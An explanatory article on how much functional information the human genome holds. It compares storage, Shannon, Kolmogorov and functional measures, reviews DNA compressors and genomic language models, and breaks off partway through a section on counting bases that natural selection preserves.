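# How much functional information the human genome contains

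## What it means to say how much information a genome holds

The human genome is the complete DNA sequence that a person inherits. One copy is about 3.1 billion chemical letters long. There are only four different letters, so a copy fits in about 750 megabytes (MB) of computer storage, where a megabyte is eight million bits. Most of the sequence appears to have no effect on the organism, and estimates of how much information the genome holds range from about 750 MB to under 2 MB. Both figures appear in *Information content of DNA*, a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb. The higher figure is the most that three billion letters could store. The lower comes from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, whose estimate the post reports second-hand. He estimated that specifying human anatomy would take between ten million bits (1.25 MB) and a hundred million bits.

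AI forecasters use the size of the genome as a rough measure of how much design a capable learner needs before it learns anything, because evolution shaped the human brain largely through the genome. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines applies this idea in its "genome anchor", the hypothesis that a transformative AI model needs about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the genome has bytes.

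Estimates of how much functional information the human genome contains differ partly because of gaps in biological knowledge and partly because "information" has at least four exact meanings, which can give very different values for the same piece of DNA.

### From DNA to organism

DNA consists of two strands wound around each other, each a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. A pairs with T, and C with G. One strand therefore determines the other, so each pair, called a base pair ("base" for short), counts as one letter. Human DNA is divided into chromosomes, and body cells carry two sets of 23, one from each parent. The two sets are nearly identical, so a count of the genome's letters usually includes only one set, called the haploid genome.

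A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, a related molecule, and in the best-known case then translates into a protein. *How Much Information is in DNA?* (Dynomight, 2025) describes the steps. Certain proteins stick to a stretch of DNA called a promoter. An enzyme then opens the two strands and builds an RNA copy of one of them, thousands or tens of thousands of bases long. Other machinery cuts out most of this copy, removing parts called introns and leaving parts called exons. A ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, then moves along the trimmed RNA three bases at a time. Each triplet, or codon, stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop", and the ribosome joins the amino acids in that order. There are 64 possible codons and only 20 amino acids, so many codons are synonyms that stand for the same amino acid. Leucine has six codons, for example, although tryptophan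 has only one.

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Nurk et al., 2022) predicted 19,969. *More than 2,500 coding genes in the human reference gene set* (2024) reports counts from 19,950 to 20,485 in the three main databases and argues that these counts are much too high. By Dynomight's figures, exons take up about 1% of the genome and introns about another 24%.

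Some of the remaining DNA controls the genes. A nerve cell and a liver cell hold the same genome but differ in which genes are active, which depends on regulatory elements. When a protein binds to an enhancer, the DNA bends and makes a promoter elsewhere, typically within a million bases, more likely to become active. Silencers do the opposite. An enhancer can even lie inside an intron of another gene, so bases that are discarded from one gene's RNA may help control a different gene. Other stretches code for useful RNA that is never translated into protein, and some are structural, such as the centromeres, the attachment points used to separate chromosomes when a cell divides.

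A much larger share consists of transposable elements, sequences that copy or move themselves within the genome. *The meaning of biological information* (Koonin, 2016) attributes most of the DNA in animal and plant genomes to them. Most of these copies have decayed, and most do nothing for the organism that carries them. A few have acquired useful functions. For example, the genes for syncytins, which are proteins of the placenta, descend from retroviral genes.

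Koonin points out that a single genome sequence shows little about which bases matter, beyond a few known signals such as the codons that start and stop a protein. Testing every base by experiment is infeasible even for a virus. Mutation makes the problem tractable. Cells make fewer than one error per billion bases when they copy DNA, but they have billions of bases to copy, so errors occur all the time. Radiation and some chemicals add more. A mutation in a sperm or egg cell can pass to every later generation. If it is harmful, its carriers leave fewer descendants on average and it tends to disappear from the population, a process called purifying selection. If the mutation falls where the sequence makes no difference, whether it spreads or disappears depends only on chance.

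Over millions of years, bases that affect fitness stay the same from one species to the next, while the others change. A region with fewer changes than mutation alone would produce is under constraint, and biologists take constraint as a sign of function even when they don't know what the function is. DNA whose sequence can change without affecting fitness is called junk DNA, though it may still be chemically active. Cells copy nearly all of the human genome into RNA at some point, and in 2012 the ENCODE consortium relied on biochemical activity of this kind to claim that 80% of the genome is functional.

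### Storage capacity and Shannon information

Storage capacity is the simplest of the four measures. A sequence of n bases can take 4ⁿ different forms, and the number of bits needed to tell them apart is

capacity = log₂(4ⁿ) = 2n bits.

The capacity of a DNA sequence depends only on its length, at two bits per base. GATTACA has seven bases, so there are 16,384 possible sequences of its length and its capacity is 14 bits. AAAAAAA has the same capacity. A genome of 3.1 billion bases has a capacity of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 MB. The familiar figure of 750 MB comes from rounding the genome to three billion bases.

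Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took account of how probable each message is. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) Shannon treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages and put its meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". If a given sequence turns up in the pool with probability p, its information is

Shannon information = −log₂ p bits.

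Suppose that at some position in the genome seven people in eight carry an A and one in eight carries a G. Reading a G there yields 3 bits, and reading an A yields about 0.19. The average over the pool, about 0.54 bits, is the entropy of the position. If everybody carries an A, reading it yields nothing. If all four bases are equally common, reading any one of them yields 2 bits, so storage capacity is Shannon information relative to a pool in which every sequence is equally likely.

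How much Shannon information a genome holds depends largely on the pool of genomes it is compared with. Dynomight puts the similarity between any two people at about 99.6%, counting insertions, deletions and rearrangements as differences. Someone who already has a reference human genome can therefore store another person's in less than 1% of the space. That saving is useful for a hospital archive, but it is a poor guide to how much information evolution has put into the genome, because the most important genes often vary least and so carry almost no Shannon information relative to other humans.

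Biologists often turn the measure upside down, which causes a good deal of confusion. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, regard entropy as only potential information, the room available for a message. They define the information at a position as the maximum entropy minus the entropy observed:

information at a position = 2 − H bits.

A position where everyone has an A now scores the full 2 bits, and one where all four bases are equally common scores zero. The A/G position above scores about 1.46. This doesn't contradict Shannon's measure, because −log₂ p measures what a reader who already knows the population's base frequencies learns from one person's base, while 2 − H measures how far the population as a whole departs from randomness.

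This second convention comes closer to measuring function, but it only works if the sequences being compared have had time to diverge. Humans share recent ancestors, so their junk DNA is nearly as uniform as their genes. Koonin therefore applies the formula "vertically", to matching positions across related genomes, rather than "horizontally", along one genome, where entropy measures little more than how often each letter occurs.

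### Kolmogorov complexity

Andrey Kolmogorov's measure, which Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin also arrived at independently in the 1960s, needs no pool. The complexity of a sequence x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }.

A sequence of a million As has a storage capacity of two million bits but very little complexity, because a program to print it needs only an instruction to print A and the number of repetitions, which takes about 20 bits to specify. Most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show this in *Algorithmic Information Theory* by counting programs. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one sequence, so among sequences of a given length, fewer than one in 2ᵏ can have a program more than k bits shorter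 than itself. For DNA sequences a million bases long, this means that fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, however long x is, because a program in one language will run in another with the help of a translator of fixed length. That constant is large compared with K(x) for a sequence as short as GATTACA, but makes little difference for a genome of three billion bases.

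A more serious drawback is that no general procedure can compute K. If one could, a short program could search through all sequences in order and print the first with complexity of at least m. The program would need to contain only the number m and some fixed instructions, which take roughly 2 log₂ m bits plus a constant. For large m that is far less than m, which contradicts the premise that the sequence takes at least m bits to produce. In practice, people run a compression program and treat the size of the compressed file as an upper bound, which a better compressor might lower.

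Kolmogorov's measure and Shannon's agree on average under certain conditions. Grünwald and Vitányi give the theorem that, for any source whose probabilities a program can compute, the average complexity of its messages exceeds its entropy by at most the complexity of the source, plus a constant. The complexity of the source matters for genomes because a description of the pool of human genomes has to include the sequence that all humans share, which Shannon's measure doesn't count. Peck and Waxman (2025) point out in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that if every member of a population has the same genome, the entropy of the population is zero, while the complexity of that genome can be arbitrarily large.

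### Functional information

None of these measures asks whether the DNA does anything. Jack Szostak, a biologist who works on RNA and the origin of life, proposed one in 2003 that does, and Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, developed it with Szostak. Choose a function and a level of performance E. Let F(E) be the fraction of all possible sequences that perform at that level or better. Then

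functional information = −log₂ F(E) bits.

In the genetic code, for example, only one of the 64 possible three-base codons codes for tryptophan, so coding for tryptophan takes 6 bits of functional information, the full storage capacity of three bases. Six codons code for leucine, so coding for leucine takes only about 3.4 bits. The remaining 2.6 bits of capacity record the choice among the six codons, which makes no difference to the protein.

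Hazen and colleagues illustrate the same idea with ten-letter messages to a fire brigade. Perhaps a thousand of them, such as "FIREONMAIN", would bring an engine to roughly the right street. A thousand out of 26¹⁰ possible messages is about 37 bits (36 in the chapter). They also use laboratory data from Carothers and colleagues on short RNAs that bind GTP, a small molecule found in cells. A tenfold gain in binding strength required about 10 more bits, so the better binders were about a thousand times rarer among random sequences.

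The amount of information therefore depends on which function is chosen and how well it must be performed. An RNA may catalyze one reaction well and no others. For a whole genome, the natural choice of function is survival and reproduction, but then the definition must also include the environment. Adami and colleagues give the example of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes respiratory disease. By their measure, its genome holds just under a million bases' worth of information inside a nose and close to none almost anywhere else, because the bacterium cannot live there.

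### Where the measures part company

The table applies all four measures to three sequences, each of them identical in every living human. All values are in bits.

| Sequence | Storage capacity | Shannon information relative to other humans | Kolmogorov complexity | Functional information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million random bases, no function | 2,000,000 | 0 | about 2,000,000 | 0 |
| A million As, no function | 2,000,000 | 0 | about 20, plus a constant | 0 |
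| A gene with 1,500 coding bases | 3,000 | 0 | at most about 3,000, plus a constant | above 0, below 3,000 |

A compression program alone can't measure how much functional information a genome holds, because a random sequence is almost impossible to compress but has no function. Decayed transposable elements are somewhat similar, because the longer they mutate without selection, the less their copies resemble one another and the harder they are to compress.

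Functional information can be high even for a sequence that a very short program could write. If a function required GATTACA repeated exactly a thousand times, only one sequence in 4⁷⁰⁰⁰ would qualify, so the functional information would be 14,000 bits. To deal with this, Dynomight proposes combining two of the measures by taking every genome that would still produce a person with the same appearance and abilities, compressing each as far as possible, and reporting the length of the shortest result. Dynomight calls this "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity" and concedes that nobody knows its value. For a forecaster who wants to know how much evolution had to specify, it is probably the closest fit of all these definitions.

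Measuring functional information directly is infeasible either way, because it requires knowing what fraction of all possible sequences work, and there are 4 to the power of 3.1 billion sequences the length of the human genome. It can instead be estimated from the number of constrained bases. If the function requires one exact base at each of k positions in a genome of n bases and leaves the other n − k free, then 4ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 4ⁿ possible sequences work, and the functional information is 2k bits, or two bits per constrained base.

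Peck and Waxman argue that this shortcut can fail badly. They use the NK model, a mathematical model of evolution that Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. A population starts with a single random genome and acquires beneficial mutations one at a time until no single-base change would improve the genome. Every base is then under purifying selection, because any change does harm. If the bases act independently, about three-quarters of them were wrong at the start and selection has corrected them all, so two bits per base is a fair count.

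Now suppose instead that the effect of each base depends on every other base, the extreme form of what geneticists call epistasis. After about ln(3L − 1) mutations, where L is the number of bases, evolution reaches a sequence that no single mutation can improve. For a bacterial genome of five million bases, that takes about 17 mutations. Counting constrained bases still gives ten million bits, even though nearly the whole genome is the random sequence it started with. The formula for functional information should give a more sensible result, about 24 bits. Each sequence in this model has about 15 million neighbours that differ by one base, and fitness varies at random among them, so a sequence fitter than all of them should rank somewhere near the top one in 15 million of all sequences.

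No real genome has that much epistasis, but some epistasis is common in living things. Nobody has measured its extent across the human genome, so two bits per constrained base is best treated as an upper limit.

Estimating the functional information in the human genome therefore takes several steps. The first is to count the bases, which determines the storage capacity, and the second is to compress the sequence to see how much of it is repetition. The third is to find the bases that selection has preserved. This result can be checked against the number of harmful mutations a species can tolerate in each generation, which limits how much of its DNA can depend on an exact sequence. The last step is to convert the functional bases into bits.

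## Counting the bases and compressing the sequence

The usual figure of 750 MB, for a round three billion bases, is accurate to within about 4%. An exact count wasn't possible until 2022 because every earlier reference genome had gaps. Most of the gaps were in stretches so repetitive that nobody could tell where the short fragments from a sequencing machine belonged. Nurk and colleagues closed them with an assembly called T2T-CHM13 (T2T stands for "telomere to telomere", or from one tip of each chromosome to the other). UC Santa Cruz (2022) puts the newly added sequence at nearly 200 million bases, or about 50 MB.

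The first release had 3.055 billion bases and no Y chromosome, because the cell line it was sequenced from has none. Version 2.0, now a standard test file for DNA compression, adds the Y chromosome of a man known as HG002, for a total of 3.117 billion bases, or 779 MB. That is slightly more than any real haploid genome, because an egg or sperm normally carries only one X or Y chromosome. The last four rows of the table use Dynomight's chromosome lengths: 2.875 billion bases for chromosomes 1 to 22, 156 million for the X and 62 million for the Y.

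| Sequence | Bases (billions) | Storage capacity (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 3.00 | 750 |
| T2T-CHM13, first release (no Y) | 3.055 | 764 |
| T2T-CHM13, version 2.0 (X and Y) | 3.117 | 779 |
| Egg, or sperm with an X | 3.03 | 758 |
| Sperm with a Y | 2.94 | 734 |
| Woman's body cell | 6.06 | 1,516 |
| Man's body cell | 5.97 | 1,492 |

Complete diploid genomes now exist too. In *When Repeats Drive the Vocabulary*, Popova, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2025) used two, one from HG002 and one from a Han Chinese person. Each has about six billion bases across the maternal and paternal copies.

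### Which count to use

A person's two copies of the genome are nearly the same sequence, so the haploid count suits questions about the species, such as how much information evolution has built into the genome. Questions about one cell or one person call for the diploid count, such as how much DNA a cell copies before it divides, how many new mutations a child is born with, or how much disk space it takes to store both parental copies.

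Confusing bases with bits gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of two, and it is easy to do because the same few numbers recur with different units. A diploid cell can store about 12 billion bits. Popova and colleagues report 12 billion bases for one person, because they joined the maternal and paternal copies and then appended the opposite strand of both. The added strands double the length but add no information.

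Dynomight's own estimate contains an error of this kind. Dynomight guesses that between 2% and 25% of a person's DNA would be enough to produce the same person, and calculates that this is 60 to 750 MB. The calculation multiplies 12 billion bits by two bits per base, although the 12 billion already includes those two bits. Without the doubling, the guess comes to 30 to 375 MB for a diploid cell, or about 15 to 190 MB for a haploid genome.

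File sizes can also mislead. Databases store DNA as plain text, one byte per letter, so a haploid genome takes up about 3.1 gigabytes. Packing each letter into two bits cuts that by three-quarters before any real compression, and an advertised compression ratio may include this step. A file can contain more than one genome's worth of sequence. The current release of GRCh38, the reference genome that preceded T2T-CHM13, has about 3.3 billion letters because it includes alternative versions of some regions.

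### How a compressor predicts DNA

A lossless compressor reproduces its input exactly. Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, describe modern lossless compressors as a model that estimates the probability of each possible next symbol, connected to a coder that turns those probabilities into bits.

The coder in most DNA compressors uses a method called arithmetic coding. It begins with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among A, C, G and T in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The base that actually comes next picks out one of the four pieces. The coder then divides that piece in the same way for the following base, and so on to the end. The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities along the way, and a binary fraction that identifies the interval needs about −log₂ of its width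 in bits. Each base therefore costs

cost of a base = −log₂ p bits,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the base that occurred. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) draws the consequence that compression depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts. The decompressor runs the same model on the bases it has already recovered, so it arrives at the same probabilities, and the compressed file doesn't have to include them.

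With no basis for prediction, each base gets a probability of 1/4 and takes 2 bits to encode. If the model instead gives A a probability of 70% and the other three bases 10% each, an A takes 0.51 bits and any other base takes 3.32. If predictions at this level of confidence are right 70% of the time, the average is 1.36 bits per base. If they are right only 40% of the time, the average is 2.2 bits, more than the 2 bits needed without prediction.

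The simplest source of predictions is a context model, which counts what has followed the last k bases whenever they appeared before. Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026), in *Hecate*, describe a DNA compressor with five such models, using contexts of 3 to 15 bases. In the 11-base model, the probability of a base s is

P(s) = (1 + 4n_s) / (4 + 4n),

where n_s is the number of times s has followed this context and n is the total for all four bases. If the context has occurred five times, followed by A four times and by G once, then A gets 17/24, or 71%, and would cost half a bit. C and T get 1/24 each and would cost 4.6 bits.

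Short contexts are useful for capturing general tendencies of the sequence, and long ones for finding copies. There are about 4.2 million possible 11-base contexts, so even a random sequence as long as the genome would contain each one about 740 times. With 20 bases, the number of possible contexts rises to about a trillion, so the same one should hardly ever occur twice by chance. When one does recur, the two stretches usually descend from a common original, and the bases that follow the first are a good guide to those that follow the second.

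A copy model makes direct use of this. Once the most recent bases match an earlier stretch, the program keeps a pointer to that stretch and predicts that the repetition will continue. In the version that Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024) describe in *JARVIS3*, after h correct predictions and m wrong ones, the predicted base gets the probability

p = (h + 1) / (h + m + 2),

and the other three bases share the remainder equally. A new copy model starts at 1/2, so its first correct prediction costs 1 bit. After 20 correct predictions in a row, the next one costs only 0.07 bits, but a mismatch at that point would cost about 6. If too many recent predictions have failed, the program drops the pointer.

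Mutation makes this harder because one changed base changes every context that includes it, so a 20-base context model can't match a copy to the original for the next 20 bases. JARVIS3 and GeCo3, an earlier compressor from the same group, handle this with additional substitution-tolerant models. These build the context from the bases they predicted instead of the bases that occurred, so an isolated mutation doesn't disrupt the predictions after it.

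DNA also contains copies that run backwards. A transposable element can insert itself into either strand, and databases record only one strand. A copy on the other strand therefore appears in the file in reverse order, with every base replaced by its partner, so GATTACA becomes TGTAATC. DNA compressors allow for this by updating two sets of counts at once, one for the sequence as written and one for its reverse complement.

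The last step is to combine the models. Hecate chooses the best of its five for each block of 80 bases and records the choice, which takes at most 2.3 bits per block. GeCo3, which Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020) present in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, feeds the predictions of all its models into a small neural network and adjusts the network after every base. This made the output 1.9% smaller over 15 test sequences than the previous version's mixing formula did. The gain was only 0.2% when the network received just the models' probabilities, without extra inputs such as how well each model had done recently.

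### Results on human DNA

JARVIS3 has achieved the best compression without using another genome as a reference. Sousa and colleagues used it to compress the complete T2T genome to about 539 MB, or 1.38 bits per base. That is 31% smaller than storing the genome at two bits per base, compared with the roughly 25% reduction that Dynomight gives as the state of the art.

| Compressor | Human sequence | Bits per base | Size (MB) |
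|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit packing | T2T-CHM13 v2.0 | 2.00 | 779 |
| gzip, strongest setting | T2T-CHM13 v2.0 | 2.02 | 788 |
| Hecate | T2T-CHM13 v2.0, as a text file | 1.56 (per byte of file) | about 615 |
| DNAGPT2 (language model) | T2T-CHM13 v2.0 | 1.47 | 573, plus the model |
| JARVIS3 | T2T-CHM13 v2.0 | 1.38 | 539 |
| GeCo3 | Whole genome, before T2T | about 1.5 | 561 |
| GeCo3 | Chromosome 4 | 1.58 | 37.6 |

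Some of these rows are not strictly comparable. Szewczyk and Rahmann compressed the database file unedited, so their figure includes the space taken by headers, line breaks and the lower-case letters that mark repeats. Hecate is designed for speed as well as small files. The GeCo3 result for the whole genome is from 2020, when about 2.9 billion bases were known. The sequence added in 2022 is mostly repeats, which take few bits to encode, so the drop from 1.5 to 1.38 bits per base overstates how much compressors have improved.

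General-purpose programs can get fairly close given enough time. One of the strongest, cmix, combines more than 2,000 models (Ma, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Traditional and Learning-Based Reference-Free Compressors for Long-Read Sequencing Data*). Silva and colleagues found that GeCo3 compressed DNA 7.7% better than cmix and was about 100 times faster. They attributed the difference to cmix's lack of models for features specific to DNA, such as inverted repeats and frequent substitutions.

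Genomic language models, a newer approach, are neural networks trained on large collections of DNA. Those that predict the next base can serve as the model in a compressor. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* tests ten such models, called DNAGPT2, which use the design of the early text model GPT-2 and were trained on DNA from many species. The best compressed the T2T genome to 1.47 bits per base, ranking fourth in a public benchmark and ahead of every general-purpose compressor. A vocabulary of 32 DNA "words" worked better than larger ones. Published models with much longer contexts did worse than DNAGPT2, but they also differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that long contexts are useless.

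Researchers usually report the performance of such models as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the number of bits per base. A perplexity of 4 means the model has learned nothing about DNA, and a perplexity of 2 means it needs 1 bit per base. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GeneZip*, report a perplexity of 2.41, or 1.27 bits per base, for an 84-million-parameter model on a validation set of human DNA. This figure is lower than JARVIS3's, but the two are not directly comparable, because the validation set is only a sample of the genome and the model had already learned from other DNA.

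Prior training matters a great deal when measuring how much information one genome contains. JARVIS3 starts with empty tables and learns only from the sequence it is compressing. A trained language model also relies on earlier training, stored in its parameters, and decompressing the file requires those parameters. A GPT-2 model of this size has roughly 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary, or about 170 MB at two bytes each. Adding that to DNAGPT2's 573 MB gives about 743 MB, which eliminates nearly all the saving.

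The problem is far worse for the largest models. Evo 2, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues introduce in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion bases. Its perplexity fell as the model grew and as its context lengthened, up to a million bases. But at two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 80 gigabytes, about 100 times as much as the human genome. A model of that size could store the whole sequence many times over, so a low perplexity on human DNA wouldn't show that the human genome is simple. The parameters add a negligible amount per genome only when the model is used to compress a great many genomes.

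### Where the savings come from

Gzip performs worse than plain packing. It replaces a string of letters with a pointer to an earlier occurrence, but it searches only the last 32,000 or so letters. In random DNA, the longest match within that window is typically seven or eight bases. Plain packing would store those in 14 to 16 bits, and the pointer takes at least as many. The genome does contain much longer repeats, but most copies are too far apart for gzip to find.

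The related program bzip2 sorts text so that letters with similar contexts end up together, but it handles only 900 kilobytes at a time. Szewczyk and Rahmann left parallel versions of both programs out of their main comparison because neither got below 2 bits per base. One of Hecate's own methods sorts the same way as bzip2 but uses far larger blocks and a better coder, and reaches 1.58 to 1.60 bits on the T2T file. Much of bzip2's poor compression therefore comes from sorting too little of the genome at once.

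Even a program that searched the whole genome would gain little from exact matches alone, because old copies are full of mutations. If two copies differ at one base in ten, their identical runs average only about nine bases. A compressor does better by predicting that each base will match and paying extra for the mismatches. Szewczyk and Rahmann give a formula for the cost of encoding one sequence when a similar one is already known. If a fraction d of the bases differ, the cost is about

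h(d) + d log₂ 3 bits per base,

where h(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d). The first term covers where the differences are, and the second covers which of the three other bases occurs at each. They use it for comparisons between people's genomes, but it applies equally to two copies of a repeat inside one genome.

| Bases that differ from the known copy | Cost in bits per base |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 |
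| 1% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.63 |
| 20% | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1.36 |
| 50% | 1.79 |
| 75% (unrelated) | 2.00 |

A recent copy therefore takes almost no space to encode, while a copy that differs at half its bases takes only about a tenth less than it would if encoded from scratch. Large families of repeats compress somewhat better than the table suggests. If two copies have each changed at 15% of their bases since they arose, they differ from each other at about 27%, and encoding one from the other requires about 1.27 bits per base. With hundreds of copies, a context model can in effect reconstruct the original sequence. Each new copy then differs from the prediction at only 15% of its bases and requires about 0.85 bits per base.

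Dynomight estimates that repeats make up 50% to 60% of human DNA. If the rest takes about 1.9 bits per base, the repeats would have to average a little under 1 bit for the whole genome to average 1.38 bits per base. This rough calculation suggests that nearly all the compression comes from the repetitive half of the genome.

Tandem repeats, in which the same unit occurs many times in a row, are the easiest repeats to compress. They include the satellite DNA around the centromeres, which older assemblies mostly lacked. GeneZip, a neural network that learns to shorten DNA before another model processes it, provides independent evidence that repeats are easy to compress. Zhao and colleagues gave it no information about which sequences were repeats, but it learned to compress both transposable elements and tandem repeats more strongly than comparable sequence without repeats.

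The Y chromosome shows how much inverted copies can help compression. It contains long palindromes, in which a stretch of DNA is followed by a nearly exact reverse complement of itself. GeCo3 compressed the about 26 million Y chromosome bases known in the older reference to 3.85 MB, or roughly 1.2 bits per base, compared with 1.58 for chromosome 4.

### Reference genomes and raw reads

Claims that a human genome compresses by more than 99% refer to storing only a person's differences from a reference genome. The program DNAzip stores one person's differences in about 4 MB. Laud, Menghani and Keralapura reduced that by 11% in *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (2020).

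The encoding formula gives about the same answer. Single-base differences between two people affect roughly one base in a thousand (d = 0.001), so encoding them takes 0.013 bits per base, or about 5 MB for a whole genome. DNAzip's result is smaller, at about 0.5% of the two-bit size.

Newer assemblies need more space because they include insertions, deletions and highly variable repeats that earlier lists of differences mostly left out. Hecate stored two people's assemblies against GRCh38 in 35.6 MB, or about 18 MB each. Szewczyk and Rahmann put the typical difference between a person and the reference at 0.6% of the genome. If these differences were all scattered single-base changes, they would take about 24 MB per person. The measured size is lower, presumably because many of the differing bases are in long insertions or deletions, each of which a program can record as a single change.

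The result also depends on which genome serves as the reference. GeCo3 encoded human DNA in about 0.42 bits per base using a gorilla genome as the reference, and chimpanzee DNA in about 0.28 bits per base using a human genome. These figures measure the difference between two species. The sequence they share, including most of the genes a primate needs, adds almost nothing to the compressed size.

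A person's second set of chromosomes adds little to the compressed size of the genome because it is so similar to the first. If JARVIS3 needs 539 MB for one copy and the other differs from it about as much as two people's genomes differ, a diploid genome should compress to about 560 MB. Two-bit packing would need 1.5 GB, so the saving is about 63%. Dynomight's estimate of 62% is nearly the same, although it assumes weaker compression of the first copy and no additional data for the second.

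Compression benchmarks for raw sequencing data also give impressive figures, which are even easier to misread. A sequencing machine outputs many short or medium-length fragments, called reads, and laboratories sequence enough of them to cover every position many times. *Large-scale compression of genomic sequence databases with the Burrows-Wheeler transform* (2012) reports compressing a human data set of 135.3 billion bases, which covers the genome 45 times over, to 8.2 gigabytes, or less than 0.5 bits per base.

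That ratio is almost three times better than JARVIS3's because each stretch of DNA appears about 45 times in the data. The compressed file is still more than ten times as large as an uncompressed haploid genome, because it must also record every sequencing error and how the reads divide up the sequence. Some tools for long reads exploit the overlaps between reads directly. One of them, NanoSpring, partly assembles the genome as it compresses. Ma and colleagues report that on human data it compresses three to six times better than general-purpose compressors and an older specialised tool. No improvement of that size is available for an assembled genome, which JARVIS3 compresses only about 1.4 times better than simple two-bit packing.

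### What the compressed size can show

The combined size of JARVIS3's 539 MB file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the T2T genome. In the 2026 compression challenge, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the unpacking program to 1 MB, which prevents entrants from hiding large amounts of data in it.

The true value can in principle be far below the limit. One file in the challenge consisted of pseudo-random numbers, which look patternless although a short formula generates them. Ordinary compressors barely reduced its size. One team suspected that the numbers came from the standard generator of the C programming language, tried 65,536 possible starting values, and found the one that reproduced the whole file. Their compressed version was 14 bytes long. The same method failed on a second file of pseudo-random numbers that had a different starting value.

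A comparable shortcut for the human genome is very unlikely. Much of the sequence comes from mutations that accumulated over millions of years, and there is no reason to think a short formula generated them. Recent progress in compression has also been slow. GeCo3 improved on its predecessor by about 3% on the whole human genome, and JARVIS3 beat the previous record for the T2T genome by about 4 MB, or less than 1%. Future compressors will probably lower the figure, perhaps with better models of how families of repeats evolved. But unless most of those mutations are predictable, the complexity of the genome will remain in the hundreds of megabytes.

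But a large part of this complexity comes from decay. An Alu element, for example, is a common transposable element about 300 bases long. When a new copy lands in the genome, a compressor can encode it in a few dozen bits, because it is nearly identical to copies elsewhere. Once 15% of its bases have changed, encoding it takes about 250 bits. When nothing recognisable is left, it takes 600 bits, the full storage capacity of 300 bases. If the copy never did anything for the organism, its functional information was zero throughout.

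Functional sequence varies in how well it compresses. The genome contains hundreds of nearly identical copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA, a main component of the ribosome. Cells need many copies, but those after the first add very little to the compressed file. Most protein-coding sequence, however, hardly compresses. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has a genome of about 4.6 million bases that consists mostly of genes, and GeCo3 compressed it to about 1.88 bits per base. The human genome is much more compressible because it contains far more repetition.

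The figures for different parts of the human genome also do not separate the useful sequence from the rest. Zhao and colleagues report that the uncompressed 84-million-parameter model needed about 1.27 bits per base for protein-coding sequence and 1.33 for introns. A random base change is far more likely to do harm in coding sequence than in an intron, but the model predicted both kinds of sequence almost equally well.

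Popova and colleagues built a dictionary of 512,000 common DNA strings for each of nine complete primate genomes by repeatedly merging frequent neighbouring strings. All nine dictionaries shared only 11,569 entries, which the team attributes to repeats that differ between species. The method may also have contributed, since even the two orangutan species have noticeably different dictionaries. Still, if a compressor mostly learns repeats that change quickly between species, its savings have little to do with the sequences evolution has preserved.

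The compressed size of a person's genome, about 560 MB for both copies together, is an upper limit on Dynomight's "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity", because that genome is one of those that would produce that person. It doesn't set a lower limit, since compression doesn't measure how many bases could change without any effect.

Some genomic language models do respond to such changes, because they were trained on many species. Brixi and colleagues altered single bases around the starting points of genes and measured how much this lowered the probability Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. Changes to the start codon had a strong effect. Within the genes, changes to the first two bases of a codon mattered more than changes to the third, which often leave the amino acid the same. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA sequences from a wide range of organisms, in which some bases vary much less than others,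 with no labels showing where the genes were.

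## Finding the bases that natural selection preserves

Biologists can look for functional bases more directly than Evo 2 does, by measuring constraint across the genomes of related species. Their estimates of how much of the human genome is under purifying selection run from about 70 million bases to more than 330 million, or roughly 2% to 11%. Much of that spread arises because the estimates cover different things. The low ones include only what humans share with mice, or only the bases that a test can identify individually, while the high ones are meant to include all bases under selection.

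### Counting changes at one base

The comparison starts with an alignment, in which a program matches each human base to the bases in other species that descend from the same ancestral position. Researchers then estimate how fast DNA changes without selection. Most studies take this neutral rate from ancestral repeats, the remains of transposable elements that inserted themselves before the species split from one another. Every species inherited the same copies, and nearly all are junk, so the differences between one species' copies and another's show how much change to expect from mutation alone.

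*Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest such comparison from the Zoonomia project, an alignment of 240 mammal species. Every species has the same base at 3.6 million positions, 19,000 times as many as chance would produce if all bases mutated at one uniform rate. Chance alone would leave about 190, or one base in 16 million. If the number of changes at a neutral base over the whole family tree follows a Poisson distribution with mean T, the probability of no change is e⁻ᵀ, which equals one in 16 million when T is about 16.6. So a typical neutral base has changed 16 or 17 times across the tree.

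The probability that a neutral base changes k times or fewer is

P = e⁻ᵀ (1 + T + T²/2! + … + Tᵏ/k!).

Suppose the alignment shows only six changes at a human base. With T at 16.6, a neutral base would have six or fewer changes in about one of every 370 cases.

| Changes at the base, across all species | Chance of so few at a neutral base | −log₁₀ of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 16 million | 7.2 |
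| 3 | 1 in 18,000 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1 in 370 | 2.6 |
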